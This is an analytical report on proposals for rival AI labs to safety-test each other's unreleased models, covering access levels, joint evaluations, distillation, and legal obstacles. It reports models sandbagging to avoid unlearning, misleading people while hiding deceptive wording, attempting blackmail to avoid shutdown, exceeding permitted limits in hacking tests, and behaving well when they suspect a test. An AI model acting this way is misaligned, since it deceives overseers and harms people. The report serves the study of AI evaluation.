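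Amodei anticipates the charge, writing that Anthropic has long argued for regulation even when this led to accusations of hype and "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes rules to suit itself. This shows only that he knew of the criticism. His commitment to admit evaluators is better evidence against the charge, because Anthropic risks embarrassing reports before any rival has to accept the same risk. The labs also did not invent the danger for publicity, since Hugging Face described the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Coxon, who gave up his job, accused Anthropic itself of recklessness.

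Zhang thinks many Chinese observers misjudge American executives' motives. She writes that political analysts in Beijing look to balance sheets and polls to explain what the executives do, and often miss how sincerely they hold their beliefs. But executives can profit from a plan they sincerely believe in. The charge of self-interest is most convincing for the limits on chips and distillation, which burden Anthropic's competitors, and least convincing for the evaluators, who scrutinize Anthropic first.

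### Did any lab accept peer review?

It is unclear whether any lab had formally accepted or refused Musk's proposal by early December 2026. The American labs' own plans and commitments differed from what he proposed.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators would see much more than Musk's reviewers, because they would work inside the company continuously, whereas a rival lab would get a week or two with a nearly finished model. They could also examine internal research models like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Since METR does not sell a competing model, it has less reason to exaggerate or copy what it finds. A lab that accepts such evaluators has less need for its competitors' opinion, although it could have both. But the arrangement covers only labs that agree to it, and Amodei's promise so far commits only Anthropic.

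On September 29, executives of major AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. China Daily describes it as calling for stronger internal controls and for reviews of AI models, but does not say who would review them. In October, Altman called the accord "much better than nothing" and said more would be needed (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*).

Regular conversation among lab leaders was the part of Musk's plan that came closest to happening. Shultz wrote on September 17 that Amodei's essay seemed to have started a dialogue among Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was trying to join. Four of the five run American companies, and Hassabis runs a division of one.

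## How could rival labs test each other's unreleased models?

Peer review would require each lab to give its competitors access to an unreleased model, whereas lab leaders can hold a call without revealing much. Musk left most of the procedure undefined, but two precedents help fill in the details. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and the US government examines some models before their release.

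### The steps of a review

A developer would begin a review by telling its competitors that a model was nearly ready and giving them access. US officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Tests of a nearly finished model apply to the product people will use, but they leave the developer little time to fix anything. The developer would also have to explain how to run the model properly, since a poor setup can make it look weaker or worse behaved than it is.

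The reviewers would then run two kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as helping someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, an example from the Frontier Model Forum. Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do, for example whether it lies about a task it failed to finish. Musk wanted both, since he mentioned deliberate deception as well as weapons.

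A useful report would give the developer the prompts, the settings and the frequency of the bad behavior, so its staff could reproduce the problem. They might fix it, dispute it or accept it. A fix changes the model, so the reviewers would have to repeat at least the tests it had failed. A serious finding on the tenth day of a two-week review would probably delay the release.

The developer would decide first. If competitors still objected, they would turn to a government under Musk's July proposal, or to the public under his September version. Public warnings are hard to write well because a detailed description of a dangerous ability shows criminals what to try, but outsiders can't judge from a vague one whether the alarm is justified.

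### What each level of access reveals

Musk suggested that reviewers use an API, but the kind of API access would largely determine what they could find.

| Access | What reviewers can learn | What they may miss | Main risk for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Whether the product refuses dangerous requests, and which tricks defeat the refusals | What the model can do once someone gets past its safeguards | Competitors see the product early |
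| Queries with safeguards removed | How much the model could help an attacker | Why the model behaves as it does | Reviewers hold a more dangerous tool |
| The model's written reasoning as well | Signs that the model planned to cheat or lie | Plans that it does not write down | Competitors can train on the reasoning |
| The weights | How easily further training strips out the safeguards, and what happens inside the model | How the developer's training produced the behavior | Anyone who copies the weights has the model |

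A developer can switch off safeguards that sit outside the model for a tester, such as filters that scan requests and answers. But the model's tendency to refuse certain requests, learned in training, remains unless the developer supplies a different version. In their 2025 exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed only some of the external safeguards (OpenAI, 2025).

One of OpenAI's tests shows why it helps to read a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The company's o3 model had reason to believe that a high score would lead to "unlearning", the removal of abilities through further training. In its reasoning, o3 planned to get exactly half the questions right and chose which ones to answer wrongly. A reviewer who saw only the answers would have concluded that the model was mediocre. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was harder to interpret, because the model often avoided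 words associated with lying even while it was misleading people. Reasoning that contains no signs of deception therefore doesn't prove that a model behaved well.

Sharing weights would be a far bigger sacrifice for some labs than for others. Moonshot AI promised to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of its launch, so by sharing them with reviewers two weeks early it would have given up only a short head start. OpenAI would be handing over what it most wants to protect. Open-weight models also most need the deeper tests that access to weights allows, because anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Ordinary queries would reveal little about the risk from such a model.

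### What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic tried it

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models in June and July 2025 and published the results on August 27. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

All six models in the exercise were already public. OpenAI left out GPT-5 because the model was still unreleased, according to *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. The exercise therefore excluded the kind of model that Musk wants competitors to see. OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba had promoted the idea of testing rivals' models about eleven months before Musk's interview appeared in July 2026.

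OpenAI's tests covered four areas. A jailbreak, in the second row, is a prompt designed to make a model break its rules.

| Area | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Testers hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in roughly 20 disguises | The Claude models, o3 and o4-mini resisted most attempts; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave in more often |
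| Avoiding false answers | Factual questions without access to the web | The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 scenarios that tempted the model to break rules or lie, with 100 runs of each | Almost no difference between the two companies |

In one of the scheming scenarios, the model had to revise a program that measured a success rate, and its research funding depended on a low result. OpenAI checked whether the model would plant bugs to lower the number. Among the jailbreaks, simply asking how people had done something in the past worked surprisingly well on Claude, and both Claude models answered some forbidden questions when asked this way.

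Anthropic relied more on automation. According to an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, AI agents generated thousands of simulated conversations, and an investigator agent ran 50 investigations of about 100 turns each on every model. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave simulated users detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, often after little persuasion. The o3 model behaved better than Anthropic's own Opus 4 in most respects. Every model tried blackmail in invented situations where it had the opportunity and a strong motive to avoid being shut down.

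These were serious findings about models the public was already using, which is an argument for testing before release. But OpenAI wrote that Anthropic had mostly identified weaknesses OpenAI was already working on. OpenAI learned more from unusual tests, such as those on whistleblowing, that it might not have thought of itself.

The results are not a sound basis for ranking the two companies. OpenAI had developed nearly all the scheming scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller models. In some of its other tests, OpenAI sent Claude messages that people had successfully used to attack particular models, and Claude may have different weak spots. Anthropic used Claude to summarize and score much of the material. It also ran most tests in a text format that did not follow OpenAI's recommendations, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

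Automatic grading also produced errors. In one jailbreak test, a landlord who despised babies, the elderly and disabled people wanted advice on what to tell tenants. Opus 4 ignored the prejudice and explained how to screen applicants lawfully. The AI grader marked this as a failure but passed Sonnet 4, which bluntly refused. After reading many such cases, OpenAI's staff concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. Under Musk's plan, a reviewer who didn't check the grades by hand could raise a false alarm about a competitor.

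Anthropic later revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the joint tests. A review system that depends on goodwill could lose a participant over an unrelated dispute like this one.

### What labs already share

The Frontier Model Forum has the only standing arrangement among several of these labs. Its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about the risks of frontier models, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

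Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and dangerous abilities such as hacking or acting without human control. By February 2026, members had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that three members were also using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors.

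But members do not share unreleased models with one another, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted. A lab can warn the others about a trick that works on many models, and each can try it on its own models. None can check whether a competitor has missed something in a model it is about to release.

The Forum could still save time setting up peer review among American labs, because it already has procedures for protecting confidential information and complying with antitrust law. It also plans to try sharing information with frontier companies that are not members, which might let xAI take part. The Forum would be an awkward host for Chinese labs, given what its members use it for. Its executive director told Congress that companies also need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them share (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

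### Testing by governments

The US government has two overlapping arrangements for testing models. In one, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical weapons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says this work began under the Biden administration.

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a process led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. The NSA's director uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. In some press accounts, the 30 days come before the public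 release, which can be later than the release to partners. The order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing.

A White House official said the administration had completed the detailed framework by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration did not publish it, a decision that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling", according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered.

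Sources who described parts of the framework to Axios said that models stay in a high-security environment during the review, employees have limited access, and logs record who uses the models. Peer review would need similar protection, but at eight competing companies instead of one government. The framework excludes open models, so a Chinese lab that published its weights would fall outside it even if the lab wanted an American review, whereas Musk's plan would cover such a lab.

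The government has backed the voluntary process with considerable pressure. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market until the company strengthened their security. On June 26 OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It launched the model broadly on July 9, after officials approved. The 13-day delay was about as long as one of the reviews Musk proposed.

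*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that no company could treat such a request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The center often criticizes Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that the president can block a release in secret, without clear standards or review by a court. That objection makes Musk's preference for testing by competitors look more reasonable than his own remarks about officials' knowledge do.

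Britain's testers have also worked on American models. A version of GPT-5.5 solved one of the complex simulated networks that UK AISI uses to measure hacking skills, according to Meserole. In a test that began on July 25, UK AISI asked agents to break into three connected simulated environments and told them which systems were off limits, but some agents went beyond those limits. OpenAI wrote that UK AISI had identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another lab's models. Specialists can therefore have trouble containing the models they test, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

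### Do officials know enough to judge a release?

Musk's claim that officials lack the knowledge is weak on measurement, as the tests of Kimi K3 showed. Davis Wright Tremaine says CAISI has a significant concentration of technical expertise. After its exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI named CAISI and UK AISI as especially useful for building common testing tools. Officials can also use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that most lab employees may not see.

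xAI itself had agreed to let CAISI review its models before release, along with Google and Microsoft, in the month before Trump's order, according to the news page *Trump ai executive order* (2026). That was about two months before Musk told The Economist that officials would struggle to judge a release. The agreement does not prove that he trusts CAISI's judgment, but it suggests that he saw some value in its tests or in good relations with the government.

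He has a better case about the final decision. Axios reported that the framework did not clearly define a national security risk or "state-of-the-art" abilities, and that various administration officials would take part in reviews. CAISI's parent agency has only a consulting role in setting the order's threshold. The people who understand a test result may therefore have little say in what happens next. Testing by competitors would not solve this problem, since Musk has not said how dangerous a model must be before they should object to its release.

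### How much work would it be?

Suppose nine labs each released six major models a year, for a total of 54. Each lab would review the other eight labs' models, or 48 a year. If each review took two weeks and the reviews were spread evenly over the year, a lab would be reviewing about two models at any time (48 × 2 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.8).

The 54 models would require 432 separate reviews, many of which would repeat the same tests. Each developer would also spend 12 weeks a year answering questions from eight competitors, if its own releases did not overlap. A large company could probably review two models at a time, but releases tend to cluster, as they did in July 2026, so a lab might have to examine four or five models in some weeks and none in others.

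OpenAI found the 2025 tests fairly easy to run, and most of the computing could be automated, but people would still have to read doubtful answers and argue with developers about them. Assigning three reviewers to each model instead of eight would cut the total to 162 reviews a year, or 18 for each lab, but would leave fewer chances to catch an unusual fault.

### Could anyone trust the results?

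The 2025 exercise offers some evidence that competitors can be fair. Anthropic published a report in which OpenAI's o3 did better than Opus 4, and OpenAI corrected errors that had made Claude look worse. But the models were already on sale, so neither lab could have delayed a rival's product by being harsh, and neither had to decide whether to call for a release to stop. Labs would find it harder to be fair with a launch worth billions of dollars at stake.

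Repeated reviews would also make retaliation easy. In the nine-lab example, any two labs would judge each other's models 12 times a year. A reviewer that raised a false alarm could expect one in return within weeks, which would discourage exaggeration but make leniency more tempting. Two labs could go easy on each other without discussing it. Leniency is also harder to detect than exaggeration, because a report that finds nothing looks the same whether the model was safe or the reviewer was lenient.

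Openness about methods would help with both problems. After the 2025 exercise, OpenAI called for more standardized testing tools, and Anthropic released test materials for others to use. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also lists Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for another model. If a lab used such a tool to support an accusation, the accused developer or a third party could repeat the test. But developers can prepare their models for tests they know, so reviewers would need to keep some tests secret, as the NSA does.

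Disputes need a referee that sells no competing model. CAISI and UK AISI could repeat a contested test, and so could METR, the research group Amodei mentioned as a possible evaluator inside labs. A referee could also rerun a random sample of the reviews that found no problems, to catch lenient reviewers. That would bring back some of the outside authority Musk hoped to avoid, but only for a small share of the 432 reviews.

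### When a model knows it is in a test

Even an honest reviewer may be misled by a model that behaves well because it believes it is being tested. Such a model could pass a review and then act differently with customers. The models in Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure reasoned about whether their surroundings were real, and one stopped its attack after concluding that they were real.

UK AISI found a similar difficulty when it replayed a July 2026 case in which Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it reported that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were in a test. Some of their improvement may therefore not appear outside tests. However, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

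More realistic tests would be harder for a model to recognize. Meserole recommends basing hacking tests on realistic threats and combining automatic tests with work by human experts. But a test that includes real websites or software can harm people. Reviewers could also check a model's reasoning for mentions of a possible test, provided the developer shares the reasoning and it includes such mentions.

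Short tests can also miss behavior that takes time to develop. OpenAI's agents built on one another's discoveries for two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. A competitor that tested a few copies of the model for two weeks would probably have seen none of this. Longer access would help, as would more tests after release, when millions of users try things no reviewer thought of. For an open-weight model, though, those later tests could only warn people, because the developer can't recall the weights.

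## What obstructs such testing between American and Chinese labs?

Longer and deeper access would help reviewers find hidden faults, but also copy the model. American officials say most of China's best-known labs already copy American models. Even if the labs prevented copying, the US government could forbid access, as it did without warning in June 2026. Both governments also have reason to worry that a rival could exploit a model's weaknesses.

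### How a reviewer could copy a model

Musk suggested testing through an API so that no lab would have to hand over its weights, but a lab can copy a model's skills without the weights, through distillation. It writes prompts that cover a skill, such as fixing bugs in code, sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers. It then trains its own model on these examples until that model tends to give similar answers. Labs routinely distill their own large models to make cheaper ones.

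A lab can train its own model on grades and reasoning collected from another lab's model, as well as on answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade work against a list of criteria so that it could use the grades as rewards when training its own model by trial and error. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. A model trained on such reasoning can learn the method as well as the result.

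Reviewers need the same reasoning for their own work, so the access that makes a review most useful also makes copying most rewarding.

### The American accusation and China's reply

On September 8, 2026, six days before Musk spoke at the All-In Summit, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly bought access from gray-market resellers. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) adds that they allegedly bought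 premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

The most damaging claim for Musk's plan is that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K3 and its predecessor K2. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* attributes the claim to US federal agencies.

China's Foreign Ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). It had made a similar threat in July, when it accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" after American officials raised the possibility of sanctions (AsiaOne, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism',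 threatens countermeasures over potential probes*, 2026). Beijing also said American companies had trained on Chinese models (AFP, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

Training on a model's outputs with the developer's permission may not be equivalent to doing so without it. Labs that publish a model's weights often permit others to train on its outputs, as DeepSeek did with R1. Anthropic forbids this, and says the Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain Claude's outputs.

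The evidence against the companies is fairly strong. Anthropic says it traced accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Just Security reported that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. But Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect their records. The evidence against the Chinese government is much weaker. The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence of state direction.

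Washington could hardly solve the problem by excluding the accused labs, because four of China's five best-known labs are on the agencies' list and only ByteDance would remain.

### Musk's own testimony

Musk's company has done some copying too. On April 30, 2026, Musk admitted under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, that xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). Bernama's *Musk Says OpenAI 'partially' Used To Train X-AI Models* (2026) gives his answer as "partially". Neither account gives the number of queries or names the models that xAI trained this way.

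Less than three months later, Musk proposed that xAI get an early look at OpenAI's unreleased models. The American agencies also listed Grok among the models that Chinese companies had copied, so xAI appears in the dispute as both a copier and a victim. Musk's testimony makes it harder to argue that only Chinese reviewers would need monitoring. A rule against training on a competitor's answers would have to set the same limits and require the same records for every participant.

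### How many queries does copying take?

The published cases range from 100,000 queries to more than 13 million. The table shows how fast a reviewer would have to send queries to match each case in two weeks, the longest review Musk suggested. The Google case comes from Lawfare and the others from Anthropic.

| Case | Queries or exchanges | Rate needed to finish in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on Google's Gemini | 100,000 | 5 a minute |
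| DeepSeek's use of Claude | More than 150,000 | 7 a minute |
| Moonshot's use of Claude | More than 3.4 million | 169 a minute |
| MiniMax's use of Claude | More than 13 million | 645 a minute |

A program can easily manage the lower rates, and a large lab could manage the higher ones unless the developer capped them. But the counts include only what the American companies detected, and they do not measure how much the copied model improved or how few queries would have been enough.

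A safety review needs far fewer queries. In the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, one set of jailbreak tests used about 1,200 prompts, the scheming tests used 1,300 runs, and Anthropic's automated investigations used about 5,000 turns per model. With simulated conversations added, a comparable review might take 30,000 queries. A cap at that level would limit each reviewer to a fifth of DeepSeek's count.

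The cap would protect one model from one reviewer, but four Chinese labs that pooled their answers would have 120,000, more than in the Google case. If five American labs each released six models a year, one Chinese lab could collect 900,000 answers annually without breaking the cap. That might be enough to copy a narrow skill, but it is well below what Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly took to improve their models' coding and tool use.

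Kimi K3 suggests that a lab can learn something from a rival's model in a short time. An American government order took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market on June 12, soon after its release. The order ended on June 30, and Moonshot launched K3 on July 16. If the agencies are right that Moonshot copied from Fable 5, it had those 16 days plus whatever time it had used before the order. K3 still trailed Fable 5 overall, so Moonshot did not reproduce the whole model.

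Yet a review would mostly give copiers a head start, since they can already access American models after release. Anthropic says that when it launched a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A two-week review would let such a company begin two weeks sooner. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that each generation lets China lock in gains just as AI is beginning to speed up AI research. If so, even a two-week lead could matter.

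A developer could reduce the risk by approving test prompts in advance and showing the model's reasoning only to a neutral referee. The developer would also have to decide whether to trust the reviewer. The American agencies recommend secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers, but telling safety evaluators about any such change. Under Musk's plan, DeepSeek would be both a suspected distiller and an evaluator. If Anthropic secretly weakened Claude's answers, DeepSeek would be testing a weaker version than the one customers use.

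Copying is a serious obstacle to generous access but a manageable one for short, capped reviews. It is a bigger problem politically, because an American company would have to explain why it was letting labs it had accused of theft test its models.

### How might US export controls apply?

American export controls cover technology and software as well as chips. If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether an AI company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply.

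In June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to the use of AI models. Its letter to Anthropic required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Mythos or Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm calls this extension of the controls to models and to access unprecedented. Commerce feared that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, Kim (2026) reported in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

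Commerce withdrew the license requirement after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), apparently before any court had ruled on it. Letting a Chinese lab query a new model may therefore be legal without a license, but Commerce could send another letter at any time. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not needed other agencies' review (S&P Global, 2026). Another 18-day ban would outlast any review that Musk proposed. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that OpenAI also agreed in June to let the administration screen the users of a new model. Officials seem very unlikely to approve DeepSeek as a user.

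Testing with Z.ai faces a further obstacle because the US Commerce Department put the company, then called Zhipu, on its Entity List in January 2025. American suppliers need a license to send it anything the export rules cover, and it is again unclear whether those rules cover a model's answers.

An order like the one in June would disrupt even reviews between American labs, because they employ many foreign researchers. xAI would have to keep its foreign researchers away from a restricted Claude model or get a license for them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tells developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

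The reviewers' advice might also be controlled technology, for example if Anthropic explained to Moonshot how to make Kimi refuse dangerous requests. The risk would be greater if the advice made the model more capable as well. That legal question is untested too. Published information generally falls outside the controls, so American labs could avoid much of the problem by publishing their safety tests for anyone to use.

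Export law is the most serious legal obstacle because it could stop Chinese labs from testing American models. Removing that obstacle may not require a new law, since the Commerce Department could license the tests under agreed conditions if the president wanted them.

### Could rivals legally confer about releases?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not bar one company from testing another's product, but competitors risk violating it when they discuss launch dates or agree that one of them should wait, because even a two-week delay that might be good for safety keeps a product off the market.

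Two Supreme Court cases show how such testing could violate antitrust law. In 1978 the court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers, and rejected the society's argument that price competition would endanger the public. A safety motive would therefore not be enough to protect an agreement between labs. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit had packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. The court let the verdict against a steel company stand. Labs that judged a competitor's model would have a similar opportunity to use safety standards to exclude a rival.

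Musk's July proposal carries less of this legal risk than his September one. American law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government, even when they hope to hurt a competitor, so labs could probably warn officials about a dangerous model. A joint public declaration that a release is unsafe would have less protection. The safest arrangement would be for each reviewer to report separately to the developer, which would then decide alone whether to delay the release.

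No court appears to have ruled on an exchange of unreleased AI models. SecureWorld points out that the American agencies that want labs to share information about distillation did not specify what legal protection the labs would have. Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle than export law, since the Justice Department can review a proposed arrangement in advance and Congress could exempt safety reviews. Until either acts, company lawyers will have good reason to limit what the labs discuss.

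### Which Chinese rules would apply?

China also controls exports of technology and data. Companies need a license to export technologies on a government list, and Beijing added some AI technologies to that list in 2020. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to get official approval before giving foreign courts or law enforcement agencies data stored in China. Exporting data that the government classes as important requires a security assessment. A test through an API would send only the model's answers abroad, so it is probably less sensitive than transferring training data or source code.

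China's rules on software flaws, which took effect in September 2021, could cause more trouble. They require the maker of a network product to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. They also forbid anyone to share details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker. If these rules cover AI models, DeepSeek could tell OpenAI about a jailbreak in GPT but could not warn Anthropic or the US government. Musk's plan to alert governments would then fail when a Chinese lab found the flaw. And if Anthropic reported a flaw in Kimi to Moonshot, Moonshot might have to pass it on to the ministry.

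Nobody seems to have tested whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw in a network product, or whether a review through an API counts as an export of technology. Chinese labs publish whole models for anyone to download, so the government evidently tolerates a lot of openness. How much these rules obstruct testing would depend on Beijing's attitude to the particular arrangement, and Chinese officials are as free to approve one as the US Commerce Department is.

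### Access bans and the danger of revealing flaws

ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access from China. Anthropic, citing national security, does not sell access to Claude there or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The companies set these limits themselves and could make an exception for reviewers, so the bans are a minor legal obstacle. They still make the arrangement unequal, because a Chinese lab needs permission to test Claude, while an American lab can download a Chinese open-weight model on the day of its release and test it without asking anyone.

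The fear behind the bans is harder to deal with. A reviewer that finds a way around a model's safeguards could keep it secret or pass it to an intelligence service instead of reporting it. China's National Intelligence Law requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese lab might be unable to refuse a request for its findings. Chinese officials have a similar reason for suspicion, because the NSA tests American models' ability to hack.

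A developer can fix some jailbreaks quickly, but the reviewer will still know what the model can do. If the review included a version without safeguards, the reviewer could go beyond the agreed tests and use it to look for flaws in real software. Even with good logs, the developer might not recognize such work in time. The reviewer also takes a risk, because its prompts go to the developer's computers. A serious test for biological weapons could show a rival what experts consider dangerous knowledge.

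Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the Amazon warning that led to the June order concerned a jailbreak in Fable 5. Anthropic said the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months. After seeing Anthropic lose two products for 18 days over such a finding, other labs have little reason to invite eight competitors to look for flaws in their own models.

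Even a US ally has had difficulty testing American models. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI before release, and that some in the British government feared companies were following Washington's protectionism. If protectionism was the reason, a Chinese lab is much less likely to get early access.

This is the most serious practical obstacle for tests of hacking and weapons abilities. It matters less for tests of whether a model lies about its work or cheats on a task, because a reviewer can run those with the ordinary safeguards on. Chinese and American labs could start with these tests and leave the testing of dangerous abilities to each country's own government.

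The trade-off is different for open-weight models. Criminals could soon find the same flaws that American reviewers find, and the lab cannot recall a model after releasing it. Anthropic also says that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which would make an early check even more valuable.

### What Chinese labs already do on safety

Chinese labs already have some safety commitments to build on. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments organized by a government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Z.ai had already signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul that May, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks stating which risks would be intolerable and what they would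 do if a model came close to posing them.

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits. The laboratory also published tests of Chinese and American models on hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and other dangers. None of the models crossed a red line, although several crossed yellow ones. An American lab could use those tests as a starting point for a shared set.

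DeepSeek included safety results in the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, roughly level with GPT-4o, and acknowledged that jailbreaks weakened it. In CAISI's tests, published that month, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 also found weak safeguards. These findings support the American complaint that Chinese safeguards are weak, but they also show how much a Chinese lab could learn from an outside test.

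The two sides would also disagree about what is harmful. China requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment that covers political content as well as crime and discrimination. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. A Chinese reviewer might fail Claude for its normal answers to these questions, so a joint list of tests would have to leave out politics.

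### What research says rivals can share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest study of this problem in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They assess four kinds of safety work against four dangers: joint work might make AI everywhere more capable, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give someone a chance to do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

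| Kind of work | Example | A main danger between rivals | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data center's hardware and security | Less difficult |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A country shapes the standard to favor its own companies | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers or testing software | A rival uses them to build stronger models | More difficult |
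| Evaluations | Running joint tests of a model | The tests reveal secrets about weapons or hacking | More difficult |

Peer review is in the last row of the table, so Musk chose one of the harder places to begin. Bucknall and colleagues write, however, that rivals should not necessarily avoid the difficult areas. They add that writing a shared set of test questions carries limited risk, while a joint exercise may require privileged access to the models. Methods for getting the best performance out of a model are especially sensitive, since a rival can use them to improve its own.

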